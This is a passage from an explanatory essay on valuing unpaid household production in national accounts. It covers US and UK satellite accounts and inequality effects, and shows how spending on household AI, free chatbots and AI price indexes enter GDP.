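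Canadian women did 60.1% of the unpaid hours, but every method gives them a smaller share of the value. Opportunity cost does so because women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned in 2019. Replacement cost has the same effect to a lesser degree. Men did most of the repairs, outdoor maintenance and rubbish, for which hired workers earned an average of C$21.79 an hour in 2015, compared with C$15.60 for the tasks that women did more of. Pricing by task removes the effect of who does the work, but it keeps the market's low pay for cleaning and care.

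### The choice of wage and inequality

The wage used to value chores also affects how equal a country looks. *When unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care get a dollar value* (2026), an article for general readers by Leila Gautham and Nancy Folbre, illustrates this with two families, each with two adults and two children. In one, both adults have jobs and together earn $150,000. In the other, one adult earns $110,000 and the family does 45 more hours of chores a week. At a housekeeper's wage of $17 an hour, those extra hours are worth $39,780 a year, which shrinks the gap between the families from $40,000 to $220.

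Valuing the hours at opportunity cost requires a wage for the adult at home, who does not have one, so the comparison between the families depends on an assumed wage. If that person could have earned $40 an hour, the extra hours alone would be worth $93,600, and the one-earner family would look $53,600 better off than the other.

The academic study behind the article, Gautham and Folbre's *Household Production Time and Inequality in Material Living Standards in the U.S* (2026), covers 1965 to 2018. No American survey has both time diaries and detailed incomes for whole households over that period, so Gautham and Folbre used the diaries to predict each adult's unpaid hours from characteristics such as age, family, education and employment, and attached the predictions to people in the income surveys. They added the value of those hours to each household's money income to get what they call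 extended income. They compared households at the 90th percentile of the distribution with households at the 10th.

| Measure of income | Change in value of unpaid work, 1965–2018 | Growth in the ratio of top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Money income only | – | 40% |
| Plus unpaid work at a housekeeper's wage | −25% | 66% |
| Plus unpaid work at each adult's own wage | +46% | about 49% |

Both rows that include unpaid work are based on the same predicted hours, but the value of that work fell by a quarter at a housekeeper's wage and rose by nearly half at people's own wages. Hours fell, mostly because women's unpaid work dropped from 37 hours a week to 24 while men's rose only from 12 to 15. Wages in general rose enough to outweigh the drop in hours, but housekeepers' wages did not.

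Under both methods, inequality in extended income grew by more than inequality in money income, but for different reasons. With housework valued at a housekeeper's wage, poorer households lost more because unpaid work made up more of their extended income, 56% near the bottom in 1965 compared with 21% near the top. The value of that work then fell by about a quarter in both groups, which reduced the growth of extended income by 14 percentage points near the bottom and 6 near the top. As a result, extended income near the bottom fell slightly over the period, even though money income there rose by 29%. With housework valued at people's own wages, the gap grew because top pay rose faster and high earners increasingly married each other, which concentrated the value of housework in rich households.

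Gautham and Folbre prefer the housekeeper's wage because they want to measure the services families receive. They also tried doubling that wage, since hiring help for irregular chores may cost more than the standard rate, and the top-to-bottom ratio still grew by about 62%. So the finding that inequality rose by more than money income suggests looks robust, though the difference is much smaller when they value the hours at people's own pay.

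Valuing housework at a housekeeper's wage also lowers measured inequality in any one year, partly because of how the method works. Every hour gets the same value, and rich and poor households do similar amounts of housework, so adding its value must narrow the gap between them. The method does not capture any extra work that richer households get done in an hour, for example because they have better equipment.

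### Why agencies mostly choose replacement cost

National accountants value unsold goods and services at the market price of similar ones whenever they can. Peter Hill, an economist whom Schreyer and Diewert quote at length, argued that consistency with this rule requires valuing housework at a hired worker's wage. Opportunity cost makes the value of housework "depend on who does the work", while the accounts are supposed to measure the work itself. A lawyer who earns five times a cleaner's wage does not iron five times as fast. Gautham and Folbre make the same point more cautiously. They think it unlikely that productivity at home varies with qualifications as much as pay does, but admit that replacement cost errs the other way by assuming that productivity does not vary at all.

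Agencies also have practical reasons to prefer replacement cost. Time-use surveys include retired people, students and the unemployed, and estimating opportunity cost means inventing a wage for each of them. Replacement cost requires only the wages of people paid to do the work. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses housekeepers' wages in its satellite account.

Hill's other objection concerns enjoyment. Some people garden for the exercise and would otherwise go to the gym, so it is unclear what they have given up. Van de Ven and colleagues describe an attempt by OECD economists to price enjoyment directly, using surveys that ask people how they felt during each activity. Americans were 2.2 times as likely to be in a negative state of mind during paid work as during unpaid work, so the method prices an unpaid hour at 1/2.2, or about 45%, of the wage. For the five G7 countries with data,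 this puts the labour in unpaid services at 20–40% of GDP, between the two usual estimates. The step from feelings to money is weak, however, because the share of people who feel bad during an activity does not measure how bad they feel or how much housework got done.

Economists who prefer opportunity cost reply that Hill's complaint is irrelevant to measuring welfare. Two people with equally clean homes are not equally well off if one had to give up far more to get theirs clean. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) argues that full income "takes utility seriously" because it covers a person's whole day, including paid work, unpaid work and leisure.

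Valuing hours at the wage given up makes sense for Becker's full income, but it is a poor way to add housework to GDP. In Schreyer and Diewert's model, a person's own wage is the right value only in a total that also includes leisure. The OECD's opportunity cost figures for the G7 include housework but not leisure, so they overstate production and do not measure welfare.

Schreyer and Diewert applied the full method to 2008, assuming that the unemployed and everyone over 65 cannot choose their hours. Adding household production at replacement cost raised consumption by about 50% on average. Adding leisure and the personal value of doing housework brought the total to more than 2.5 times ordinary consumption. Norway's consumption per person rose from 81% of the American level to 109%, while Mexico's fell from 31% to 29%. They call these figures orders of magnitude, partly because they had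 to assume that every employed person can choose their hours, which they say is clearly untrue.

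## Adding equipment and materials, or valuing the output directly

Cooking takes a stove and ingredients as well as time, so a full household account has to cover more than people's hours. The input method adds the cost of equipment and materials to the value of the hours. The output method instead counts the meals or journeys a household produces and prices them at what a business would charge. The United States uses the input method, and the United Kingdom mostly uses the output method. Household production in 2024 was about 19% of GDP in the American account and 52% in the British one.

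### What a home-cooked meal costs

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats a household as a firm that its members own. The firm sells meals, childcare and clean rooms back to them at market prices and makes no profit, so its output is worth exactly what it costs to produce. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, writes that cost as

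*gross output = RK + WL + PM*

K is the household's stock of durables, such as its stove and car, and R is the yearly cost of using each dollar's worth of them. L is the unpaid hours, and W is the hourly pay of a domestic worker. M is the materials the work uses up, such as food and fuel, and P is their price. Without PM, the equation gives value added, RK + WL.

Suppose a family spends 45 minutes cooking dinner with $9 worth of ingredients. At $18 an hour, the labour is worth $13.50. The cost of the equipment is harder to calculate because the family bought it years ago. *Home Productivity* (Bridgman 2013) sets R, the annual cost per dollar of equipment, equal to the rate of return the household could have earned on the money plus the rate at which the equipment loses value. If the kitchen equipment is worth $3,000, the return is 5% and the loss of value is 10%, the equipment costs $450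 a year. That is 50 cents a meal if the family cooks 900 meals a year.

| Part of the meal | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stove, refrigerator, pans | RK | $0.50 |
| 45 minutes of cooking | WL | $13.50 |
| **Value added** | RK + WL | **$14.00** |
| Ingredients | PM | $9.00 |
| **Gross output** | RK + WL + PM | **$23.00** |

A restaurant bill also covers ingredients, so the figure to compare with it is the $23. GDP already includes the $9 the family spent on groceries, so the extended account moves that amount from consumption to inputs and records a $23 meal as consumption instead. This raises the total by $14.

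Durables need a similar correction. Ordinary GDP counts a washing machine as consumption in the year someone buys it and leaves out the services it provides afterward. BEA's household account treats the purchase as investment and adds the machine's services to consumption for as long as the household uses it, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Economic Value of Household Production* (2019).

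### The American results for 2024

Household production made up 16% of extended GDP in 2024 and 30% of extended consumption. The consumption share is much higher because households produce only consumption services, while GDP also includes investment and government services. Consumption also includes the full value of a home-cooked meal, including the ingredients.

The 16% is a share of extended GDP, which includes household production. Of every $100 of extended GDP, households produce $16 and the ordinary economy produces $84, so household production equals 19% of ordinary GDP (16/84). That is close to GAO's estimate for the same year. Both estimates take their hours from the American Time Use Survey, so their agreement is some evidence about the wages and the choice of activities, but not about the accuracy of the survey's time diaries.

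In 1965 household production equaled 37% of ordinary GDP, on an older version of the account that counted more durables. Most of the decline since then came before 2003, and the share fell only slightly from 2003 to 2024.

Bridgman splits the total into seven services that follow the new international guidance. In billions of dollars, the 2024 account looks like this:

| Service | Gross output | Materials | Value added | Share of value added |
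|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 2,849 | 1,480 | 1,370 | 24% |
| Housework | 1,141 | 96 | 1,046 | 19% |
| Household management | 1,084 | 96 | 989 | 18% |
| Transport | 1,139 | 207 | 932 | 16% |
| Childcare | 667 | 0 | 667 | 12% |
| Shopping | 489 | 0 | 489 | 9% |
| Adult care | 155 | 0 | 155 | 3% |

Ingredients make up more than half the value of home-cooked meals, which is why nutrition accounts for 38% of gross output but only 24% of value added. The paperwork that AI assistants do seems to belong under household management, which is valued at almost a trillion dollars. That category also includes repairs, maintenance and gardening, and the published table does not separate them, so the account has no figure for paperwork alone.

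Households produced 88% of what Americans consumed in 2024 in the category that combines household management with its closest market equivalent, administrative and support services. The share was 67% for food and 16% for education, health and social care. Businesses buy most of the administrative services sold on the market, so those services don't reach consumers directly.

### Computers, care and shopping

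BEA has no survey of what people use their appliances for, so Bridgman assigns them by rule. All the food people buy to eat at home goes to cooking. Half the value of household appliances goes to cooking, because of stoves, and half to housework, because of washing machines. Half the value of cars and fuel goes to household transport, because people also drive to work and for pleasure. Bridgman's earlier paper, *A Disaggregated View of Household Production Trends*, used a quarter for cars. These rules are rough, but they matter little while labour makes up nearly all of the value added.

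The account leaves personal computers out of household capital because they have large leisure uses as well as helping with household work. A laptop that someone uses only for bills and tax returns adds nothing to the value of household management. Housing is excluded for the same reason, but this does not change extended GDP because GDP already includes housing services. Excluding computers does change it, because GDP includes the purchase of a computer but not the services it provides in later years. The exclusion also fits poorly with the treatment of cars, which have leisure uses too but are counted at half. A survey of how people use their computers could support a similar split.

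Childcare, adult care and shopping are valued by labour alone, so a baby monitor, a stairlift or a device that reminds an elderly parent to take medicine adds nothing to the recorded value of care. If it saves a carer an hour, that value falls by an hour's pay. The only materials counted are food, fuel and household supplies, so a monthly fee for an AI assistant is recorded as ordinary consumption, not as an input to household work.

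Bridgman argues that errors in assigning equipment are unlikely to matter much because household production uses so little of it. That is reasonable for 2024, but it would be less so if machines took over a large part of the work, because the account would no longer count the hours people had spent on it and would record little of what replaced them.

### Counting meals, journeys and childcare

The UK uses a different method for its household account. The Office for National Statistics' *Household Satellite Account, UK* (24 November 2026 edition) values unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP. The provisional estimate for 2025 is £1.6 trillion, also 52% of GDP.

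For most household services, British statisticians count the units that households produce, multiply by a market price, and subtract the goods used up in the work. The method for meals that the Office for National Statistics set out in 2016 values the calories people eat at home at the price per calorie they pay when eating out, so it doesn't require data on cooking time. If a family dinner contains 2,000 calories and people eating out pay £1 per 100 calories, the dinner is worth £20. Subtracting £7 for ingredients and £1 for the dinner's share of shopping trips leaves £12 of value added.

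Other services have their own units and prices:

| Service | What statisticians count | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Miles travelled | Fares for taxis and minicabs |
| Childcare | Hours for which each child is outside formal care | A childminder's hourly charge per child |
| Laundry | 5-kilogram loads | Market price of a wash |
| Adult care | Hours of care that people receive | Derived from the cost of residential care |
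| Cleaning, DIY, gardening | Hours of work | Wages, plus materials and an allowance for profit |

Cleaning, DIY and gardening have no obvious unit of output, so the British account uses the input method for them instead. The allowance for profit is meant to keep these services comparable with the others, because a taxi fare or a childminder's charge already includes profit.

Statisticians count childcare by starting with the 8,760 hours in a year and subtracting the time a child spends in school, nursery, hospital or another formal setting, along with an estimate of the time the child spends alone. Children under five spent an average of 720 hours in formal care in 2019, which leaves up to about 8,000 hours for parents and others. When formal care hours fell by 45% in 2020, during the pandemic, the estimate of unpaid childcare rose automatically, whether or not parents changed what they did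 in any given hour.

Subtracting the right amount of materials is difficult too. The Office for National Statistics sorts foods into five groups by how likely people are to cook with them, and counts between 0% and 100% of the spending on each group as ingredients. Dried rice counts in full because nobody eats it raw. Fresh fruit counts at 50% because people may bake it or eat it as it is. The 2026 edition changed the criteria for which goods qualify as inputs, which lowered the estimates of value added back to 2005. The December 2025 edition had put value added at 61% of GDP for 2023, so most of the drop to 52% probably comes from the new criteria rather than from any change in British homes.

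Calories are a crude measure of cooking because they don't reflect the quality of a meal, and a family that cooks as often as before but eats fewer calories appears to produce less. Nutrition services fell from 8.1% of GDP at their pandemic peak to 4.4% in 2024, largely because people consumed fewer calories at home.

The units also leave gaps where AI is used most. No service in the British account covers a household's own paperwork, although the hours of adult care may include helping someone with their finances. Driving oneself counts as transport even in a self-driving car, because the driver still has to supervise it, but the definition does not address a car that needs no supervision.

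### Why the British ratio is so much higher

British households do not do nearly three times as much unpaid work as American ones. The gap depends heavily on which services one compares:

| Share of GDP, 2024 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 4.4% | about 5% |
| Transport | about 16% | about 3% |
| Everything else | about 32% | about 11% |
| **Total** | **52%** | **about 19%** |

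For cooking, two quite different methods give nearly the same answer. For transport, the British figure of £458 billion is about five times the American one relative to GDP. A taxi fare covers the driver's time, the vehicle, insurance, the firm's overheads and the miles driven without a passenger. BEA values the same trip at a domestic worker's wage for the minutes it takes, plus a share of the cost of the car and fuel. It also excludes commuting and leisure journeys because they fail the third-person criterion. The British account includes driving, walking and cycling when they replace paid transport.

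Childcare probably explains much of the remaining gap. Suppose a father spends a Saturday at home cooking and cleaning while his two children play. The American account records the cooking and housework but no childcare, because it counts only main activities. The British account records childcare for both children all day, valued at what a childminder would charge for each. Childcare for two children is therefore worth twice as much as for one in the British account, while the American account gives an hour of a parent's time the same value regardless of the number of children. The British total also includes volunteering, which BEA leaves out.

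The British estimate is closer to what families would pay if they bought these services one by one, while the American estimate is closer to the value of the work families did. The 52% and 19% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

The National Research Council's *Beyond the Market* (2005), whose panel also recommended quality-adjusted wages, advised statisticians to estimate inputs and outputs separately and compare them. In market accounts, the two should in principle be equal, so any gap points to errors in the data. In household accounts, they can differ even when the data are accurate. A family washes a few shirts at a time, while a laundry washes hundreds, so the same clean shirt takes different amounts of labour. The panel's extreme case is someone who tries to clear a toilet, gets the tool stuck and has to call a plumber. The input method values that person's time at a positive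 wage, although the work produced nothing.

The UN's Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts prefers the input method and recommends the output method where a country has no time-use data. It also wants countries to compare the two methods and reconcile large differences.

### Output per unpaid hour

Household labour productivity is the amount a household produces per hour of unpaid work, adjusted for price changes. It should rise when a machine does part of a chore, but whether it does so in the accounts depends on the valuation method.

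Suppose a household spends two hours a week washing four loads of laundry, then buys a better machine that cuts the time to one hour. Domestic workers earn $18 an hour, the weekly cost of the equipment rises from $2 to $4, and a laundry would charge $10 a load after subtracting the cost of soap and electricity.

| Four loads a week | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2 | 1 |
| Value added, input method | $38 | $22 |
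| Value added per hour, input method | $19 | $22 |
| Value added, output method | $40 | $40 |
| Value added per hour, output method | $20 | $40 |

The household has as many clean clothes as before, so the output method shows no change in household production and a doubling of productivity. The input method shows household production falling by 42% and productivity rising by only 16%.

The equation explains why. Dividing value added by hours gives

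*value added per hour = W + RK/L*

The number of loads washed does not affect measured output per hour, which equals the wage plus the cost of equipment per hour. A person who works twice as fast with the same equipment therefore has the same measured productivity. A higher wage also adds little if the price index used to adjust for inflation follows domestic workers' pay, because the index then cancels most of the increase. Measured productivity then grows mainly when people use more equipment per hour of work, and BEA's 2026 account counts little equipment and no computers.

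With this method, Bridgman (2016), in *Home productivity*, made the first estimates of productivity for American households as a whole, covering 1929 to 2010. Output per unpaid hour grew steadily after the Second World War and then slowed in the late 1970s. The 2013 working paper gives the annual rates:

| Growth in output per hour, per year | Home | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1977 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
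| 1978–2010 | 0.02% | 1.6% |

These figures include housing as well as appliances, so they show more growth from equipment than the 2026 account could. By 2005 an hour of work at home produced $23.69 of value added, compared with $44.19 in the market. Bridgman concludes that slower productivity growth at home encouraged families to buy more services. A common theory holds instead that appliances raised productivity at home and freed women to take paid jobs, which fits the earlier decades better.

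Bridgman suggests several reasons for the slowdown. Nearly every home had a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner by the 1980s, and later purchases did not reorganise housework in the same way. Computers transformed parts of the market economy but had less effect at home because housework does not depend much on information. This last explanation fits cleaning and cooking, but not tax returns or insurance claims.

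The slowdown may also come partly from the estimation method. If skilled women left housework for paid jobs and the people remaining in paid domestic work were also less skilled, domestic workers' pay would lag, and the estimate would count the lower wage as lower productivity at home. Gautham and Folbre's finding that housekeepers' pay failed to keep up with other wages fits this explanation. Using a broad index of domestic prices instead of one for the household sector also raises productivity growth after 1978 from 0.02% to 0.8% a year. That is still slower than before 1978, so some slowdown seems real, but the 0.02% figure is too sensitive to the choice of price index to be taken literally.

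Evidence that does not depend on measured productivity suggests that machines did save work. Bridgman found that the hours Americans spent on housework fell after 1965, yet households did not buy more cleaning and laundry services to make up for it, and the share they produced themselves rose slightly. The most likely explanation is that washing machines and dishwashers took over some of the work.

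The output method can record such gains for meals, journeys and laundry, provided statisticians also know the hours spent on them. The Office for National Statistics has collected nine waves of time-use data since April 2020 and plans to use them in the household account. For cleaning and childcare, the unit of output is an hour, so measured productivity cannot rise. Household paperwork would need a unit such as completed tax returns or paid bills, and neither the British nor the American account has one.

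## Where spending on household AI enters GDP

When a household uses AI for its paperwork, a household account may not record the work, but any money that someone pays for the AI enters the calculation of GDP. The payer may be the household, an advertiser, an investor or a firm that works for the household, and statisticians record each payment differently. The table follows five payment routes through one country's accounts, using invented sums. The free chatbot has two rows because payments from advertisers and investors produce different entries. Intermediate use means the inputs that firms buy and use up, which are excluded from value added.

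| What happens | Household consumption | Intermediate use | Imports | Recorded in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household pays a domestic company $240 a year for a chatbot | $240 | $100 of computing | – | $240 |
| Advertisers pay $30 to reach the user of a free chatbot | $30, within the price of the advertised goods | $30 of advertising | – | $30 |
| Investors cover the $30 cost of serving the user of a free chatbot | – | $30 of computing | – | $0 |
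| A household buys a domestically made robot for $20,000 | $20,000 | – | – | $20,000 |
| A household pays $100 to a cleaning firm, which spends $5 of it on AI | $100 | $5 of AI services | – | $100 |
| A household pays a foreign company $240 a year for a chatbot | $240 | – | $240 | $0 |

The last column shows what statisticians record for each route, not how much the economy grows. A household that starts paying $240 for a chatbot probably spends less on something else.

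### Subscriptions and free chatbots

If the chatbot company spends $100 of the $240 subscription on rented computing, its value added is $140, and the other $100 is the value added of the computing firm and its suppliers. GDP includes the full $240 however much or little the subscriber uses the chatbot, but it doesn't include the value of the time saved or the finished tax return.

The rules for free services appear in the UN's *Digitalisation*, a late draft of the 2025 SNA's chapter on digital products. A commercial firm's output is valued at what it sells for, so the service that a free chatbot gives its users is recorded as zero. The advertising that the firm sells is recorded as an input that advertisers buy. *Digitalisation* argues that advertisers recover this cost through their own prices, so a household might pay $30 of advertising costs when it buys a mattress. Total consumption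 is then correct, but the $30 is recorded as spending on mattresses. Where paying subscribers subsidise free users, the subscription price includes the cost of serving the free users.

Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them, so their use has no entry of its own in household consumption. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites May 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4% of users were paying for that plan.

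The drafters conclude that free products do not lower measured output, because a firm's other sales at least cover its operating costs. A company that is spending its investors' money may not earn enough to do that. Suppose a chatbot company rents $30 of computing to serve a free user and earns nothing from that user. The computing firm's value added rises by $30, and the chatbot company's falls by $30 because it has bought an input without selling any output, so GDP does not change.

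Some of this cost can still enter GDP as investment. Under the draft rules, when a software supplier collects data on its users to build up its data assets, the expense counts as capital formation. A chatbot company that keeps conversations to train its next model could therefore record part of the cost of free use as investment, although nothing would appear under household consumption.

### Firms that use AI, and foreign providers

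When a household pays a cleaning firm $100, statisticians record $100 of consumption whether or not the firm planned the visit with AI. Usually neither they nor the household know if it did. How statisticians treat the firm's own spending on AI depends on the contract. Under the draft rules, a software licence is an asset if it lasts more than a year or, for practical reasons, if it lasts one year and renews automatically. A shorter licence is intermediate use. A care agency that pays $50 a month for scheduling software therefore adds nothing to GDP beyond the fees it charges, while an agency that pays $600 for a one-year licence that renews automatically adds $600 of investment. A household's annual licence is consumption even if it renews automatically, because the accounts do not treat the household as producing anything with it.

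Coyle and Poquiz find that official statistics hardly track AI as an input. Surveys of firms tend to group AI services with other software services, and adoption surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends or on what. In two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. Firms also get AI inside products they already buy, such as Microsoft 365, so there may be no separate purchase to record.

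If AI lets the cleaning firm cut its fee from $100 to $80, household spending falls by $20. Real GDP, which leaves out changes in price, should stay the same, because the visit is identical and only its price has changed. If the firm keeps its price and does a better job, real GDP should rise, but only if statisticians adjust the price index for the improvement. Coyle and Poquiz report that official statisticians have done virtually no work on such quality gains in services.

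A $240 subscription to a foreign chatbot adds $240 to both household consumption and imports. GDP subtracts imports, so the value added counts in the provider's country. The import can be hard to identify because providers shift work between data centres. The drafters concede that it can be hard to know where the computing took place, though they consider the payments easier to follow. For a country that only imports such services, they suggest estimating imports from what its businesses consume, but that does not cover household subscriptions. If a spending survey records the subscription but the trade statistics miss it, measured GDP is $240 too high. If both miss it, GDP is correct but consumption is too low.

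### The same robot at home and at work

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and cleans for five years. As with a washing machine, a household's purchase adds $20,000 to consumption in that year and nothing afterwards except electricity and repairs. A cleaning firm that buys the same model adds $20,000 of investment, and if it charges clients $8,000 a year for the robot's work, it adds that sum every year as well. Ignoring electricity and repairs, the totals are:

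| | Household's robot | Cleaning firm's robot |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in the year of purchase | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| GDP in each of the next four years | $0 | $8,000 |
| **GDP over five years** | **$20,000** | **$60,000** |
| Minus wear on the robot | – | $20,000 |
| **Net total over five years** | **$20,000** | **$40,000** |

The difference follows from the production boundary. An investment good is something a producer uses to make other things, and under the SNA a family that cleans its own floors is not a producer. Its robot therefore counts as consumed on the day it arrives, as a sofa does.

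Half of the $40,000 gap between the two GDP totals arises because GDP is a gross figure. It counts the firm's robot when the firm buys it and again, gradually, in the cleaning fees that pay for it. Net domestic product removes this double counting by subtracting the wear on equipment. The remaining $20,000 is the value of the cleaning beyond the cost of the robot. The accounts record this value for the firm but not for the household, although a satellite account can treat the two robots alike.

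GDP can therefore change depending only on who owns the robot. If the household rented the robot for $8,000 a year instead of buying it, the rental company would make the investment, the household would buy a service, and the robot would add $60,000 to GDP over five years for the same cleaning. If robot makers move from sales to subscriptions, GDP will rise even if the robots do the same work as before.

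### AI as an asset in the 2025 SNA

The 2025 SNA introduces AI as a distinct asset. The draft chapter describes AI as the capability of a computer program to recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. It places AI in the class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to publish an "of which" line showing how much of the software total is AI. According to an IMF presentation on the new rules, statisticians value an AI system at its market price if a firm buys it, and at what it cost to make if a firm builds it for itself. They record training data separately if the firm could use it again. When an AI system improves through use, they record no investment because the cost is probably small, but they may assume that the system will last longer.

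Hardly any household AI appears on the new AI line. A chatbot subscription is classified as a service and a home robot as a consumer good. A cleaning firm's robot is also left off the line, because equipment that contains AI is still classified as equipment. The UN guidance note behind the change nevertheless began with the home, saying that AI had been "particularly noticeable in the consumer electronics market".

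The first draft did not mention AI services. After someone pointed this out in the global consultation, the UN Statistics Division proposed adding "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a paragraph on cloud computing. The same section describes cloud computing as mainly an input that firms use to produce other things. That description fits a bank's use of AI better than a family's.

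In comments the UN collected on the proposal, statisticians also doubted whether they could find separate figures for software, AI, data and databases. Coyle and Poquiz share this concern. British and EU statistics, for example, combine the development of new software with purchases of copies, which hides most of what a separate line for AI would show. Companies also spread their data centres over several countries, so it is hard to say which country an investment in AI belongs to.

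Coyle and Poquiz see a circularity in the value of data. The SNA values data at the cost of producing it, but the same data becomes more valuable when a better model can learn from it, so the value of the input depends on the value of the output. AI-generated content is also hard to value. The accounts treat a song that earns money for years as an asset, valued at its cost or its market price. An AI-generated song can cost almost nothing to make, and nobody has defined what a unit of it would be.

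### No line for AI in the American accounts

The United States has not yet produced an official figure for AI's share of GDP. The national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate its effects indirectly from figures for each industry. In June 2026, BEA's director, Arora (2026), listed measuring AI among the problems that statistical agencies "are grappling with".

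*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2026) sets out what a separate account would require. The bureau would start with the supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and who buys it, then pick out the relevant products, isolate the AI part of each, and calculate the value added. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking, but no category contains only AI. Those for chips, published software, data services and research all include other things. Separating out the AI would mean buying private data or reading the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia, because new questions in government surveys would take many years to yield results.

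Their plan covers the production of AI but not its use at home. A finished account could show AI companies' sales and employment, but a free chatbot would still have no value in household consumption unless the bureau chose to impute one.

For now, AI is visible in GDP mostly through the equipment and buildings behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports "formidable investment in 2025" in data centres. Much of that spending goes on foreign chips and servers, and subtracting those imports from GDP offsets part of the investment. Federal Reserve economists quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) say that these imports and the lack of a separate line for AI in the accounts make it hard to measure how much AI has added to recent growth.

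### Who produces the value of a free chatbot

A free chatbot is plainly worth more to its users than the zero in household consumption. Economists disagree about who produces the missing value.

One approach treats the free service as barter: the user lets the company collect data and receives the service in exchange. The draft SNA chapter encourages countries to show this barter in an extended account, outside GDP. Both sides of the exchange must have the same value, and the drafters considered four ways to set it: the company's cost of providing the service, its value to users, the value that users place on their privacy, and the company's gain from users' attention and data. They chose the cost because it is the easiest to estimate and matches the way the accounts value data.

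For a user who costs $30 a year to serve, the extended account adds $30 to the company's output and $30 to household consumption. It also adds $30 to household income, as rent for permission to collect the user's data, so household saving does not change. The drafters call it rent because letting someone observe you is not production. The $30 stays out of GDP because the standard accounts already treat the free service as an input the company uses up in making advertising, and adding it to household consumption would count it twice.

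Schreyer (2019), in *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production*, argues that the barter approach cannot explain how much people value free digital services. Facebook earned about $50 billion from advertising in 2017 and had 2 billion users, or $25 for each. Choice experiments that asked people what they would accept to give it up put its value at about $500 per user a year. Schreyer asks why a profit-maximizing company would settle for $25 if its customers would pay $500. He thinks it unlikely that Facebook ignores profit and implausible that the experiments are vastly wrong, so he concludes that the $500 measures a different product, which the household makes from its own time, a computer and free access to the network. Facebook supplies one of the inputs, much as a mill supplies flour for home-baked bread.

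Treating the household as the producer has a practical advantage. If the accounts instead credited the other $475 to Facebook, statisticians would have to impute profits that the company never earned and exports to its users abroad.

Inferring a second producer from the $475 gap is less secure. A company cannot charge each user exactly what the service is worth to them. Any single price drives some people away, which makes a social network less valuable to advertisers and the remaining users. Giving the service away can therefore be the most profitable choice even if many users would pay a great deal. The gap would also probably be smaller if both figures covered the same people, because the $25 is an average over users worldwide, while the experiments were part of a study of the American economy.

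Schreyer's argument suits household AI better than it suits Facebook, because preparing a tax return meets the third-person criterion and browsing a social network does not. A taxpayer who uses a free chatbot still gathers the documents, answers questions, checks the figures and files the form, so it is natural to call this household production with a free tool. The argument weakens as the AI does more of the work. If an AI agent finds the documents and files the return, the household contributes little except permission, and most of the production would seem to be the provider's.

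Neither approach changes GDP itself. Schreyer's simulation adds the leisure that Americans produced with Facebook to GDP. This changes annual growth between 2004 and 2017 by −0.04 to about +0.2 percentage points, depending on how much the growing number of users improved the service, which nobody has measured well.

### A price index that falls 94% a year

Even when a household pays for AI, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in what the household gets. To measure real consumption, they divide spending by a deflator, a price index meant to account for quality. If a chatbot costs $20 a month for two years while its answers get much better, a simple index shows no price change, so measured real consumption doesn't grow. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the usual methods of adjusting for quality work best for goods such as cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable.

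In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a deflator meant to capture the improvement. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. They sorted models into tiers by performance on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and tracked the lowest price in each tier every month. At constant performance, the price of a token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens a year later. Answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, which offset some of the gain. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, so the price of AI output fell by about 94% a year.

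Korinek and McKelvey note that even in fast-moving fields such as semiconductors, statisticians regard declines of 20–30% a year as unusually large. The choice of deflator has an enormous effect on real consumption. Suppose a household spends $240 on AI in each of two years:

| Fall in the price index | Real consumption in the second year, at first-year prices |
|---|---|
| None | $240 |
| 25% | $320 |
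| 94% | $4,000 |

The effect would also show up in national figures. BEA measures real growth as an average of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones. Suppose household AI makes up one-thousandth of consumer spending, and its price falls while spending on it and everything else in the economy stay the same. Total real consumption would grow by about 0.03% if the price fell by 25%, and by about 0.8%, a large part of a normal year's growth, if it fell by 94%.

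Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all American AI activity takes place on a separate island. The island imports electricity and human labour, sells AI services to everyone else, and invests in new models. Its GDP in 2025 was about $251 billion at current prices, up from $42 billion in 2023. Adjusted for quality, it grew about 27-fold in each of the two years, to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the American economy produced in 2024.

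The adjusted figure values the AI output of 2025 at the prices of 2023, when nobody would have bought anything like that amount. Korinek and McKelvey present their index as a measure of what AI could produce and do not claim that today's headline figures are materially wrong. As an upper bound, they estimate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into the final goods and services that people buy. Their estimates start from computing power, not sales, so they include free use, but they do not separate households from firms.

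Benchmark quality is a poor guide to AI's value to a household. A family needs only one tax return a year, even if AI becomes 16 times cheaper. Weaker models could already handle much of what people ask for at home, such as a recipe or a shopping list, so better scores on hard questions add little. Scores also do not reflect the cost of one wrong figure on an insurance claim. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for simple tasks or for tasks with only marginal benefits. Developers pay token prices, but a household with a flat subscription gains from lower prices only if its plan lets it do more.

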